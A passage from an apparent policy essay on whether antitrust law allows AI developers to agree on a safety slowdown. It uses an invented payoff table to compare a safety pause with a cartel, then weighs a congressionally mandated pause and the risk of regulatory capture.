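To see the case for letting companies agree to a slowdown, suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to train a new model now or wait. The invented figures below are what each outcome is worth to them, in billions of dollars, including what they would pay to avoid a disaster.

| | B trains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains now** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 10, B gets 2 |
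| **A waits** | A gets 2, B gets 10 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

A earns more by training now whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore train and get 5, although each would get 8 if both waited. They can reach that outcome only if each can trust the other to wait. Felstead points out that whatever makes a pause trustworthy, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, is also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

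But the same table also describes a cartel if "trains now" is replaced with "sells as much as it can" and "waits" with "cuts output to raise prices". Both companies still prefer 8 to 5. So the fact that developers want a joint slowdown doesn't show whether the slowdown would be a cartel. A slowdown would also save them money, since a company that no longer fears a better rival can spend less on training and charge its subscribers the same price.

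A real safety pause leaves buyers worse off, as a cartel does, but it also makes the public safer. A court can look for signs of that benefit in the pause's terms. A pause that ends once outside testers confirm that the companies have fixed a named danger is much more credible than one the companies can extend whenever they like. The bill's written notice would help, because the companies would have to specify the danger in advance, though it would help more if the public could read it.

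A cartel is the better documented of the two dangers. The engineers in the 1978 case used safety to justify a ban on price competition, whereas there is no known case of antitrust law preventing a pause in AI development. But money can usually repair the harm from a cartel, and it may not be able to repair the harm from an AI disaster. That is a good reason to protect the exchange of safety information now, but a weaker reason to let four companies privately choose the pace of the whole industry.

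### If the government sets the pace

Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The law would also bind developers that had refused to join an agreement, and its terms would be public. Politicians who reject an antitrust exemption may still accept such a law. Hawley, who firmly opposed letting the companies collude, had proposed a federal licensing body for AI with Richard Blumenthal in 2023.

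A law protects companies from antitrust liability only for what it requires. If Congress ordered a 60-day wait before companies use a new model for research, and the companies privately agreed on 90, subscribers could still sue over the extra 30 days. Subscribers could also sue if Congress merely told the companies to agree on a suitable pace, unless it also gave them an antitrust exemption.

Antitrust law also does not prevent regulatory capture. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid a group of railroads from campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though the railroads wanted to damage a competitor. AI companies have the same freedom to lobby together for a compute threshold or a waiting period that suits them. They could legally persuade Congress to order a slowdown on terms they had written, even though they could owe triple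 damages for arranging the same slowdown among themselves.
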